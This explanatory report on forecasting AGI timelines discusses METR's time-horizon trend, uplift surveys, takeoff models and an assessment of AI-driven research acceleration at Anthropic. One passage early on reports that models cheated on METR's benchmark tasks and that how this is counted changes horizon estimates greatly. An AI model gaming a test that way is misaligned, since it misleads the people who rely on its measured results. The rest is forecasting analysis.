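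A horizon of 15 hours refers to how long a task would take a person, not how long the AI works. The AI may finish such a task in minutes, and it may still fail at many tasks that would take a person only one hour.

In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which expanded the collection of tasks from 170 to 228. The doubling time depends a good deal on the trend's start date.

| Models released | Doubling time of the 50% horizon | Growth per year |
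|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 onwards | 131 days | 7-fold |
| 2024 onwards | 89 days | 17-fold |

METR rounds the first figure to seven months. The second is a little over four months, and forecasters commonly use four. In November METR updated its results with much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, could by then complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

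The individual horizons are quite uncertain. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 5 hours 20 minutes, with a range from just under 3 hours to just over 12. Changing the tasks and the testing software raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. The way METR counts cheating can change an estimate even more. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, GPT-5.6 Sol had a horizon of about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust.

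The usual reply is that the growth rate matters more than the exact horizon. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* argues that it makes little difference whether a model's true horizon is 12 hours or 16. If the horizon doubles every four months, that difference amounts to less than two months of progress.

The slope seems fairly robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for failed human attempts and for uncertainty about how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but that would move a forecast by only about five months at the faster rate. The analysis could not rule out that METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which might also distort the slope.

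Some doublings of the time horizon may also be easier than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) fitted a flexible curve to the relation between how long a task takes humans and how difficult it is for AI. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was under 4 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was an hour, so some of the fast growth between them may come from this easier range. Outside it, the relation is close to a straight line, so the more recent doublings are easier to compare with each other.

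### From a horizon to a date

If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, then

date = today + doubling time × log2(target horizon ÷ current horizon)

The 80% horizon reported in May 2026 was 3 hours 6 minutes. A target of one work-year, or 2,000 hours, is 645 times as long, so reaching it requires log2(645), or 9.3, doublings. That would take 37 months, until mid-2029, if the horizon doubles every four months, or 65 months, until late 2031, if it doubles every seven.

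The table repeats this for a target of one work-month (167 hours), and for the working week (40 hours) reported in November.

| Starting horizon | Target | Doublings | At four months each | At seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 hours, May 2026 | Work-year | 9.3 | June 2029 | October 2031 |
| 3.1 hours, May 2026 | Work-month | 5.7 | April 2028 | September 2029 |
| 40 hours, November 2026 | Work-year | 5.6 | October 2028 | March 2030 |
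| 40 hours, November 2026 | Work-month | 2.1 | July 2027 | February 2028 |

These dates span more than four years, and any of them is a defensible extrapolation of METR's trend. In the top row, the doubling time matters most, since increasing it from four months to seven adds 28 months. Choosing a work-month instead of a work-year as the target subtracts 14 months at the faster rate and 25 at the slower one. The doubling time matters less when fewer doublings remain, and from the November value the choice of target can matter more.

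The newest value brings the work-year forward by 9 to 20 months, probably mostly because it is based on a lower success rate. The 40-hour figure is presumably METR's usual 50% horizon, while the figure from May is an 80% horizon. If the 80% horizon is again about a fifth of the 50% one, it had reached about 8 hours by November. From there, it would reach a work-year in July 2029 or July 2031, close to the dates in the top row. So the horizon had grown about as fast as a forecaster assuming a four-month doubling time would have expected.

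### What horizon would count as AGI

The formula needs a target task length, and METR's data can't be used to set one. Kokotajlo cut his requirement for an Automated Coder from three years of work to one based on his judgement of how a single model performed. Sarma and colleagues suggest a lower threshold for forecasters with long timelines, who they think should reconsider once AI can complete software projects of several weeks without help.

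It is also unclear whether very long horizons mean much. AI Productivity quotes Cotra as expecting horizons of over 100 hours by the end of 2026, a scale at which "the whole concept of time horizon starts to break down". People rarely do a year of work as one task. They split it up, show it to others and change the plan when something goes wrong. Timing people on such tasks is impractical, because three attempts at a one-year task would take three person-years.

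One argument for a long target is that an AI that could finish a year-long project would have to notice its own mistakes, keep track of what it had done and change course when necessary. Alexander thinks present systems lack these abilities, among others. A year may be too demanding, since most knowledge-work jobs consist of much shorter tasks. But METR's scale is based mostly on software work, so reaching a work-year on it would be better evidence for an Automated Coder than for AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs.

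### Benchmark tasks and real work

Data from inside AI companies gives much shorter horizons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, examines how the company's researchers use coding agents. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks staff delegated to them. They did well at checking on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of finished models. The 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks suggests a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours, while the best models reach about 40 hours on METR's tasks.

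The gap is wider at 80% success. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with a figure of 26.7 hours for the best AI in September. Its ratios imply an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, or 133 and 177 times shorter.

Those ratios probably exaggerate the gap. The 26.7-hour figure was reconstructed from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, not measured by METR, and it is well above the 8 hours or so that the November results suggest. It is also for the best model available anywhere, which staff may not have been using. When Naam compares the same models, the ratios fall to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google, which are still very large.

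Several things probably explain this. Companies train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. This works best when a computer can check the result, as it can for most code and mathematics. An AI can also check its own work on such tasks and try again, as Greenblatt's agents did. METR's tasks are also self-contained, so the people who do them start without background knowledge, much as the AI does. By contrast, an engineer at OpenAI who already knows the company's code may need only an hour for something that would take an outsider a day.

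Critics of Naam's comparison have argued that the index may be the wrong measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and that some of the delegated tasks may be impossible. Impossible tasks could greatly affect the 80% horizon. If a quarter of tasks at every length have no solution, even a perfect worker succeeds only 75% of the time and so has no 80% horizon. This is less of a problem for METR because it vets its tasks and has often watched people complete them.

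If 12 minutes is nevertheless the right starting point, task length must double 13.3 times to reach a work-year. That would happen in spring 2031 if each doubling takes four months and in mid-2034 if each takes seven. Using real tasks instead of benchmark tasks therefore delays the date by roughly two to three years, about as much as assuming the slower doubling time.

Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict, which would push the date back further. Four months is a short period for estimating a growth rate. But if the finding holds up, it weakens forecasts near 2031 more than the low starting point does, because it means that METR's doubling time is too short for real work. A low starting point alone would only delay the date.

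METR has begun to test work that needs judgement. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported that capabilities were also getting harder to measure. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. On test design, though, the newest models had gone from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. AI is improving at this kind of work too, but Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

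### Whether computing power will run short

Alexander expects a worldwide shortage of computing power from about 2028. The main reason to expect slower growth is that the present pace quickly becomes very expensive. If companies each year add 2.5 times as much capacity as they did the year before, in three years they will be adding almost 16 times as much as now. Better chips would provide some of that increase, but the rest would require larger budgets, more chip factories and more electricity, all of which take time to arrange.

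Suppose the shortage lengthens the doubling time from four months to eight at the start of 2028. Starting from 3.1 hours in May 2026, the horizon doubles about five times by then and needs a little over four more doublings to reach a work-year. At eight months each, those take nearly three years, which moves the date from mid-2029 to late 2030, a delay of about a year and a half. The delay would be shorter if AI were already closer to a work-year when the shortage began.

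Growth could also slow, regardless of chip supply, once reinforcement learning stops taking a larger share of training budgets. That share was small at first. If it was 2%, a company could increase its spending on reinforcement learning 25-fold just by raising the share to half. After that, the spending can grow only as fast as the whole budget. This temporary expansion may partly explain the short doubling times since 2024.

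Neither kind of slowdown was visible by November 2026. New capacity was still doubling every nine months, and METR's time horizon was growing faster than its long-run rate. A chip shortage might also matter less if algorithms kept improving at the same pace. Kokotajlo expects them to, but Alexander doubts it.

### Whether growth is faster than exponential

An AI that could do any task a person can, however long, would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling can never reach. If AI ever gets there, its horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. Later doublings may also be easier. Someone who can manage a one-year project probably needs few new skills to manage a two-year one, while going from hour-long tasks to day-long ones may require learning how to plan.

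Even a small effect of this kind changes the result a lot. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon grows from 3.1 hours to a work-year in 25 months instead of 37. The doublings then become so quick that the horizon reaches infinity 40 months from the start, in September 2029, only about three months after a steady exponential would reach a work-year.

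In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had this shape. It fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier data on four measures of capability, including the ECI and the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, and checked how well each curve predicted the following six months. One of the curves was hyperbolic, which means it reaches infinity at a finite date.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence that progress had sped up. The best fit overall was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models, which appeared in 2024, work through a problem at length before they answer. Their arrival brought a one-off jump, followed by progress two to three times as fast. A straight line on METR's logarithmic scale represents exponential growth at a constant rate, so this looks more like one change of pace than a continuing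 acceleration. But several accelerating curves fitted nearly as well, so it is unclear which description is right.

The three measures that showed acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. The fourth, based on the WeirdML test, showed none. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies haven't focused their recent training on that kind of problem. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which could be too little data to detect a real acceleration.

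The pace has since increased a second time, with METR reporting a roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic in November. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range as about 1.3 to 3 times. The blogger nostalgebraist doubts that AI's help with the research was the main cause. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, the blogger points out that OpenAI's scores on the ECI also began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to have been the cause. Anthropic's scores showed no such change until late 2025. Each company may therefore have sped up once, when it began to use reinforcement learning on a large scale. If that is right, Anthropic's progress should continue at its new pace, and there is no particular reason to expect another doubling.

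## Models of AI taking over AI research

A straight trend line may put AGI too late, because AI increasingly helps with the research that improves it. Suppose a milestone is five years away at the present pace. If AI's help leaves that pace unchanged in the first year, raises it to 1.5 times the present pace in the second and to twice the present pace in the third, researchers make 4.5 years' worth of progress in three years. If the pace then rises to 2.5 times the present one, they finish the remaining half-year's worth in less than three months.

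Such a speed-up would be slowed because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and because testing ideas takes computing power, which extra AI labour doesn't provide. METR's latest doubling times also already reflect whatever AI contributed to the models of 2025 and 2026, so forecasters who start from those doubling times should add only the help that is still to come, or they will count the same help twice.

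Early forecasters didn't account for AI speeding up AI research. The roboticist Hans Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, compared computers with the number of operations a brain performs each second. In 1988 Moravec expected human-level AI by 2010, and in 1999 he changed his date to 2040, while Kurzweil and Legg settled on the late 2020s. In a 2020 report, Cotra instead estimated how much computation it would take to train something like a brain. She counted better algorithms as extra computation and arrived at a median of 2050 for AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE set the target in the same way but also model the automation of AI research. They split this research into many tasks and estimate how much more effective compute it takes to go from automating 20% of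 them to automating all of them. Davidson's model first gave 2040 for AGI. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than its inputs assumed, and with newer data it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to the AI Futures Project. GATE gives 2034.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project thought that the abilities of existing AI were by now a better guide than the brain. Its AI Futures Model, published in December 2025, uses METR's time horizon to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. It then simulates a leading AI company in a loop:

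1. **Inputs.** The modellers project the company's computing power and human staff for each year. They expect growth in both to slow as chips, investment, energy and recruits run short.
2. **Coding.** The model adds human programmers and AI agents together into a single amount of coding labour. As AI improves, the share of coding tasks it can do rises along an S-shaped curve. The curve levels off slightly above 100%, so at some point AI can do them all.
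3. **Experiments.** More coding labour lets the company set up experiments faster, but it also needs computing power to run them. If computing power lags behind, extra coding labour helps less and less.
4. **Research taste.** Better taste gets more progress out of each experiment. AI's taste improves as effective compute grows.
5. **Algorithms.** The results of the experiments make algorithms more efficient, and each further gain takes more research than the last.
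6. **Effective compute.** The model multiplies the efficiency of the algorithms by the computing power used for training. The higher total means more capable AI, and the loop returns to the second step.

The Automated Coder milestone arrives when effective compute reaches the required level, and the Superhuman AI Researcher follows once AI's research taste is also good enough. A rough conversion from research ability to general ability then gives dates for TED-AI and superintelligence.

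Only some of the inputs come from data, and the modellers guessed the rest. They therefore run the model many times, drawing inputs from ranges they consider plausible, and report the spread of dates. The dates depend heavily on the assumed shape of the time-horizon trend. Kokotajlo thought time horizons would grow faster than exponentially. When he assumed exponential growth and left his other inputs unchanged, the Automated Coder arrived in 2034, five years later than in his original forecast. When he combined exponential growth with the recent doubling time of about four months, it arrived in 2030.

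With Lifland's median inputs and faster-than-exponential growth, the group's old model for *AI 2027* predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, while the new one predicted it in December 2031. About two years of this five-year difference came from the new model's lower estimate of how much AI would help with research before it could do all the coding. The old model left out diminishing returns, so if AI permanently doubled research effort, algorithms would keep improving twice as fast, however hard new ideas became to find.

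In the old model, AI also produced large speed-ups well before the superhuman coder. In the new one, AI that is halfway to the superhuman coder provides much less than half of the eventual speed-up, even on a logarithmic scale. Half of that difference came from a bug in the old model and half from the choice of a more pessimistic curve. The remaining three years came in roughly equal parts from slower growth in computing power and staff, from accounting for the computing power that experiments need, and from revised inputs.

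### METR's eight-parameter model

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. One of them controls how sharply the time-horizon trend bends upwards, and changing it alone can move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Thomas Kwa of METR thought the time horizon was too poorly defined to determine that parameter's value. In February 2026 he published a model that has eight parameters and doesn't use the time horizon, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*.

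The model has two equations. The first gives the share f of AI research tasks that AI can do:

f = 1 / (1 + e^(−v(ln(C × S) − ln E)))

C is computing power, S is the efficiency of algorithms, and C × S is effective compute. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v is how quickly automation responds to further growth. The second equation gives the rate at which algorithms improve:

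dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

L is the number of human researchers. The exponents α and ζ determine how much research the company gets from extra labour and extra computing power. A higher β means ideas get harder to find more quickly.

The feedback comes from the term L / (1 − f). People work only on the tasks AI can't do, so when AI does half of all tasks, each remaining task gets twice as much human labour. At 99% automation, each gets 100 times as much. Progress speeds up far less than this, because α is low. If α is 0.2, roughly the middle of Kwa's range, 100 times the labour makes algorithms improve only 100^0.2 ≈ 2.5 times as fast.

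We can check Kwa's date roughly by hand. He assumed that AI could do 25% to 50% of the tasks in January 2026, and that each year algorithms were becoming 5 times as efficient and computing power was growing 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold. With the middle values of his ranges, going from 37.5% automation to 99% takes about 2 million times as much effective compute. At a steady 13-fold a year, that growth would take 5.7 years, until late 2031.

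Kwa's simulations have a median of late 2032, though he also gives it as mid-2032 in the same note. So the feedback doesn't make this model any faster than a straight-line projection from 2026. Algorithms in the model improve very quickly, but slower than exponentially. Automation seems mostly to offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas and the slower growth in computing power that Kwa assumes after 2029.

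Some of Kwa's assumptions are deliberately cautious. AI never reaches 100% automation in his model, so people remain a bottleneck, and the model has no separate research taste that could become superhuman. However, he assumes that computing power and labour can replace each other more easily than the AI Futures Model does, which makes his dates earlier. The date depends most on β and v. Raising β to 0.9, near the top of his range, moves the median to 2034, and Kwa thinks the median would move past 2036 only if β were high and automation were slow.

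Kwa concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. That may be too strong. He based his inputs on other forecasting models and on asking around, so his agreement with the AI Futures Model is only partly independent. He also couldn't test his model on past data, because AI did hardly any AI research before 2025. He spent about 15 hours on the project and doesn't put much weight on the exact date.

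### Extrapolating uplift

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project made uplift its preferred way of dating the Automated Coder. Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up work, so an uplift of 1x means that AI gives no help at all. Lifland and colleagues therefore extrapolate uplift minus one, which they expect to grow roughly exponentially until shortly before the Automated Coder. Their simplest version needs only three inputs:

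months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log2((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated that programmers at the leading companies worked twice as fast with AI, an uplift of 2x. He also estimated that uplift minus one was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20x. On these estimates, uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log2(19) ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from mid-August 2026, the Automated Coder would arrive in spring 2028.

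The table changes one input at a time.

| Input changed | New value | Doublings needed | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| Uplift now | 1.04x | 8.9 | Spring 2030 |
| Uplift now | 1.2x | 6.6 | May 2029 |
| Uplift now | 4x | 2.7 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time | 3.5 months | 4.2 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time | 8 months | 4.2 | June 2029 |
| Uplift needed | 10x | 3.2 | December 2027 |
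| Uplift needed | 32x | 5.0 | September 2028 |

The uplift needed for an Automated Coder has the least effect on the forecast date. The full AI Futures Model implies 32x, but Kokotajlo lowered it because AI can also do coding tasks in less efficient ways that the model leaves out. Using 32x delays the date by less than four months. This low sensitivity to the threshold is the method's main advantage over using the time horizon, where forecasters' guesses at what an Automated Coder needs have ranged from a month of human work to many years.

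Present uplift matters much more, and estimates of it differ widely. A METR trial found an uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x, which METR thought was too low. Anthropic's staff gave an average estimate of 4x in an April survey. Across these estimates, the forecast date for the Automated Coder ranges from late 2027 to spring 2030, even with the same doubling time. Greenblatt's private estimate was 1.7x for AI research labour as a whole, so his figure for coding alone would presumably be higher.

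The doubling time comes mostly from the same surveys. Over seven months, the uplift that Anthropic's staff reported rose from 1.25x to 4x. Uplift minus one therefore grew 12-fold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Part of the rise came from Claude Mythos, which was well ahead of Anthropic's usual trend, and correcting for that gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

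These forecasts had little direct evidence of how much AI was speeding up a whole company's research. METR provided some in November, after the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes about fifteen interviews and a review of internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free use of its models.

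METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

| How METR estimated the speed-up | Result |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
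| Other reasonable ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 not surprising |

METR gave two possible explanations for why the figure was lower when all developers were included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

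METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but considered this substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Other factors probably contributed when progress first sped up in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

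Readers can't check a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted it because it could help other developers move faster. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were uncertain about it too. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities.

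The public data is also consistent with a less dramatic reading. On the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the index scores and found that they fit a single jump when Mythos arrived, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. Such a jump would not repeat every year. However, METR's evidence suggests that a jump isn't the whole explanation. The case for acceleration also depends on models that Anthropic hasn't released, since public models alone could show little more than a jump, as Mowshowitz concedes.

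In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) suggests a different cause. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but companies also use computing power for experiments, and Anthropic may have been running many more of them. In Kwa's equations, if the exponent on computing power is about 0.7, near the middle of his range, algorithms improve twice as fast when computing power for experiments rises 2.7-fold above its usual trend. Human labour would have to rise 32-fold to have the same effect if its exponent is 0.2. If Tadepalli is right, AI contributed less to the speed-up than METR thought, and the speed-up may not reinforce itself.

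Anthropic's own account had been more cautious. Its safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in the private version of the same document that it might plausibly exceed a factor of two overall. METR calculated from one of its main indicators that the factor was 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

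### The AI Futures Project's November forecast

The AI Futures Project changed its forecast five days after METR published. Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. This is close to what METR's figures give if AI caused 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9:

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

All the forecasters in the group now think that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. In August, even Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates, gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that TED-AI will arrive before 2028.

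| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
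| Use a simple model by Davidson | 2027 |
| Keep only those runs of the AI Futures Model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

Most of the dates fall within a year of each other, but the methods share a good deal of evidence. They all depend heavily on METR's assessment or on Anthropic's figures about itself. Davidson's model also assumes that better software can sustain an intelligence explosion without more chips.

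The earliest date is perhaps the weakest, because it depends on the very few runs with a speed-up as large as 1.7, and the model that produced them had just made a large error. The date moves later if the runs must also match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, because the pace in those runs rises more slowly than in most runs that match the November figure.

The group has not settled on why its model missed the speed-up. It considered both wrong inputs and a wrong structure, and called its analysis highly preliminary. One of the main causes it suspects is how the model treats coding shortly before the Automated Coder. Another clue is that in the typical run that matches METR's estimate, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher by September 2026. Uplift must also have been rising by a larger factor with each point on the capabilities index than before.

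The December 2025 changes may have contributed to the error. The modellers had chosen a more pessimistic curve for how much AI helps before it can do all the coding, and METR seems to have found more such help than the curve predicted. Going back to the *AI 2027* model would not fix this, because that model wrongly omits diminishing returns.

The November evidence is also hard to reconcile with the August uplift calculation. On Kokotajlo's inputs, programmers' uplift should have been about 2.5x by mid-November, but Cotra inferred that Anthropic's researchers were working about ten times as fast. If the formula starts from 10x in November, it predicts the Automated Coder in spring 2027. But Cotra's 10x covered all research labour, and AI probably speeds up coding the most, so coding uplift should already be near the 20x that Kokotajlo thought an Automated Coder would need. Yet METR found that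 AI could not yet do the most important work by itself. Either researchers are not working ten times as fast, or an Automated Coder needs more than 20x.

Tadepalli also objects to the step from a Superhuman AI Researcher to TED-AI. The AI Futures Model treats this step as one more stage of AI research, so faster research brings both milestones closer. People with longer timelines often argue that general ability depends on something other than AI research, such as collecting data in fields outside AI. METR's assessment covers only AI research, so it can't settle that disagreement. The objection counts against the 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 much more than against a Superhuman AI Researcher arriving in 2027.

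### Google DeepMind's evidence

By contrast, Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind said in October it had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment rather than to AI doing research.

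About 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a person to steer or contribute. If those changes took people as long as before and the other 12% took them no time, programmers would be only 1 ÷ 0.88 = 1.14 times as fast. The true figure is presumably higher, because steering an AI usually takes less time than writing the code. But the calculation shows how AI can write most of a company's code without greatly speeding up the company.

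The following month, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the company, gave a different impression in an interview. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both accounts could be true. AI may have become more useful after the October report, or it may be doing a lot of research that only maintains the usual pace as ideas get harder to find, as in Kwa's model. An executive's remark is also much weaker evidence than a measured trend.

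Google DeepMind's report is a reason not to assume that every leading company has sped up as much as Anthropic. It is a weaker reason to doubt METR's finding, since the companies may use AI in different ways. Most of these forecasts also require only one company to develop an AI that could replace researchers. However, Google DeepMind assessed itself, and Anthropic's public statement in August turned out to be more cautious than its private one.

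### Self-reported uplift and guessed parameters

Much of the evidence for these models comes from asking people at AI companies how much faster AI makes them work. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised an earlier survey of this kind for its small size, coarse questions and problematic framing. People are also bad at judging their own speed. In a trial in early 2025, experienced programmers who used AI thought it had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

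Surveys may still be useful for measuring growth. Suppose staff always report three times the true gain. Reports of 1.25x and 4x then correspond to true uplifts of about 1.08x and 2x. The reported uplifts are much too high, but uplift minus one grows 12-fold in both cases, so the doubling time is correct. It would be wrong if people exaggerated more as they became more enthusiastic about AI, or as their company talked more about automating research.

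Controlled trials would be better evidence, but they have become harder to run. METR (2026) found that newer models seem to speed programmers up, but that its method no longer gives reliable results. METR randomly chooses which tasks a programmer may use AI for, and more and more programmers refuse to take part because they don't want to work without it. The people who would slow down most without AI are therefore missing from the results, which makes the speedup from AI look too small. It is also hard to record how long a task takes when a programmer has several AI agents working at once.

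Commenters on a post by Kwa discussed another possible measure, the amount of code a company produces. If researchers used to spend half their time on other work, and every piece of code needs a fixed amount of that work, even instant coding could only double their output. A much larger rise would mean that the other work had sped up too, or that people were writing code they wouldn't have bothered with before. As an example of the second case, one commenter said that AI had made product ideas easier to test, but that their team found good ones about as often as before. Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with some of the post's assumptions.

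A model built on guessed parameters can show what the guesses imply and which one matters most, but not which are right. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) starts from the AI Futures Project's November model and splits research taste into two skills: judging whether a result from a small experiment will hold up at full scale, and judging whether the measured result has any real value. In the AI Futures Model, taste improves by 3 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. Keeping that rate for both skills gives TED-AI in June 2027, while lowering it to 0.5 for the second skill delays it to February 2029.

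Some evidence supports each side of that choice. In August, Halstead cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Anthropic's Opus 5 matched human experts' research taste on tasks with checkable answers. Lifland raised his estimate of how quickly AI's taste improves partly because of the same work. But judging real value is hard because there is often no quick way to check the answer. Models also did badly on the test-design task that Kinniment and colleagues set them.

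The exponents have an even larger effect. Cotra reached her tenfold figure by assuming that labour and computing power matter about equally. Kwa's model counts researchers rather than their speed, and his ranges allow exponents on labour from about 0.1 to 0.35. Making algorithms improve twice as fast takes 7 times as many researchers at 0.35, 32 times as many at 0.2, and about 1,000 times as many at 0.1. People who accept METR's estimate of how much AI speeds up progress could therefore still disagree widely about how much research labour AI is already providing.

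## How quickly superintelligence would follow AGI

Forecasts of a fast takeoff rely on the argument that an AI able to replace human researchers would soon lead to much better AIs, even if it were not superintelligent itself. The statistician I. J. Good made the classic version of this argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses anyone at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that since designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design better machines, and those could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

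The argument leaves open how much better each machine would be and how long it would take to build. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10% better, that successor designs one that is 5% better, and each later gain is half the one before. Even if this continued forever, the total improvement would never exceed about 21%.

Modern versions start earlier than Good's, with AI that merely matches human researchers, and they try to fill the gap. They have three premises:

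1. AI can do the work of AI researchers.
2. More research effort produces better AI, even on the same chips.
3. New improvements don't get harder to find so fast that they cancel out the extra effort.

METR's assessment of Anthropic partly supports the claim that AI can do AI research. Most people agree that extra research effort helps, but they disagree about how much it helps when computing power is fixed and how quickly good ideas run out. Most of the debate concerns this case, called a "software intelligence explosion", because companies can change software much faster than they can build chip factories.

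### The growth equation

Many recent models adapt an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain economic growth. If we leave out a constant, it is

growth rate of A = A^(−β) × R^λ

A is the quality of AI software and R is research effort. The growth rate of A is expressed as a proportion of its current level, like the interest rate on a loan. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. As in Kwa's model, the exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

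When people do the research, a company has to keep hiring just to keep A growing at a steady rate. When AI does the research, better software supplies the extra researchers. If software that is twice as good lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, R rises in proportion to A, and the equation becomes

growth rate of A = A^(λ − β)

Growth therefore speeds up if λ is greater than β. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. If λ − β is 0.2, that factor is 2^(−0.2) = 0.87. When the first doubling takes 6 months, the second takes 5.2 and the third 4.5. The total time for all the doublings is

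6 + 6 × 0.87 + 6 × 0.87² + … = 6 ÷ (1 − 0.87) ≈ 46 months

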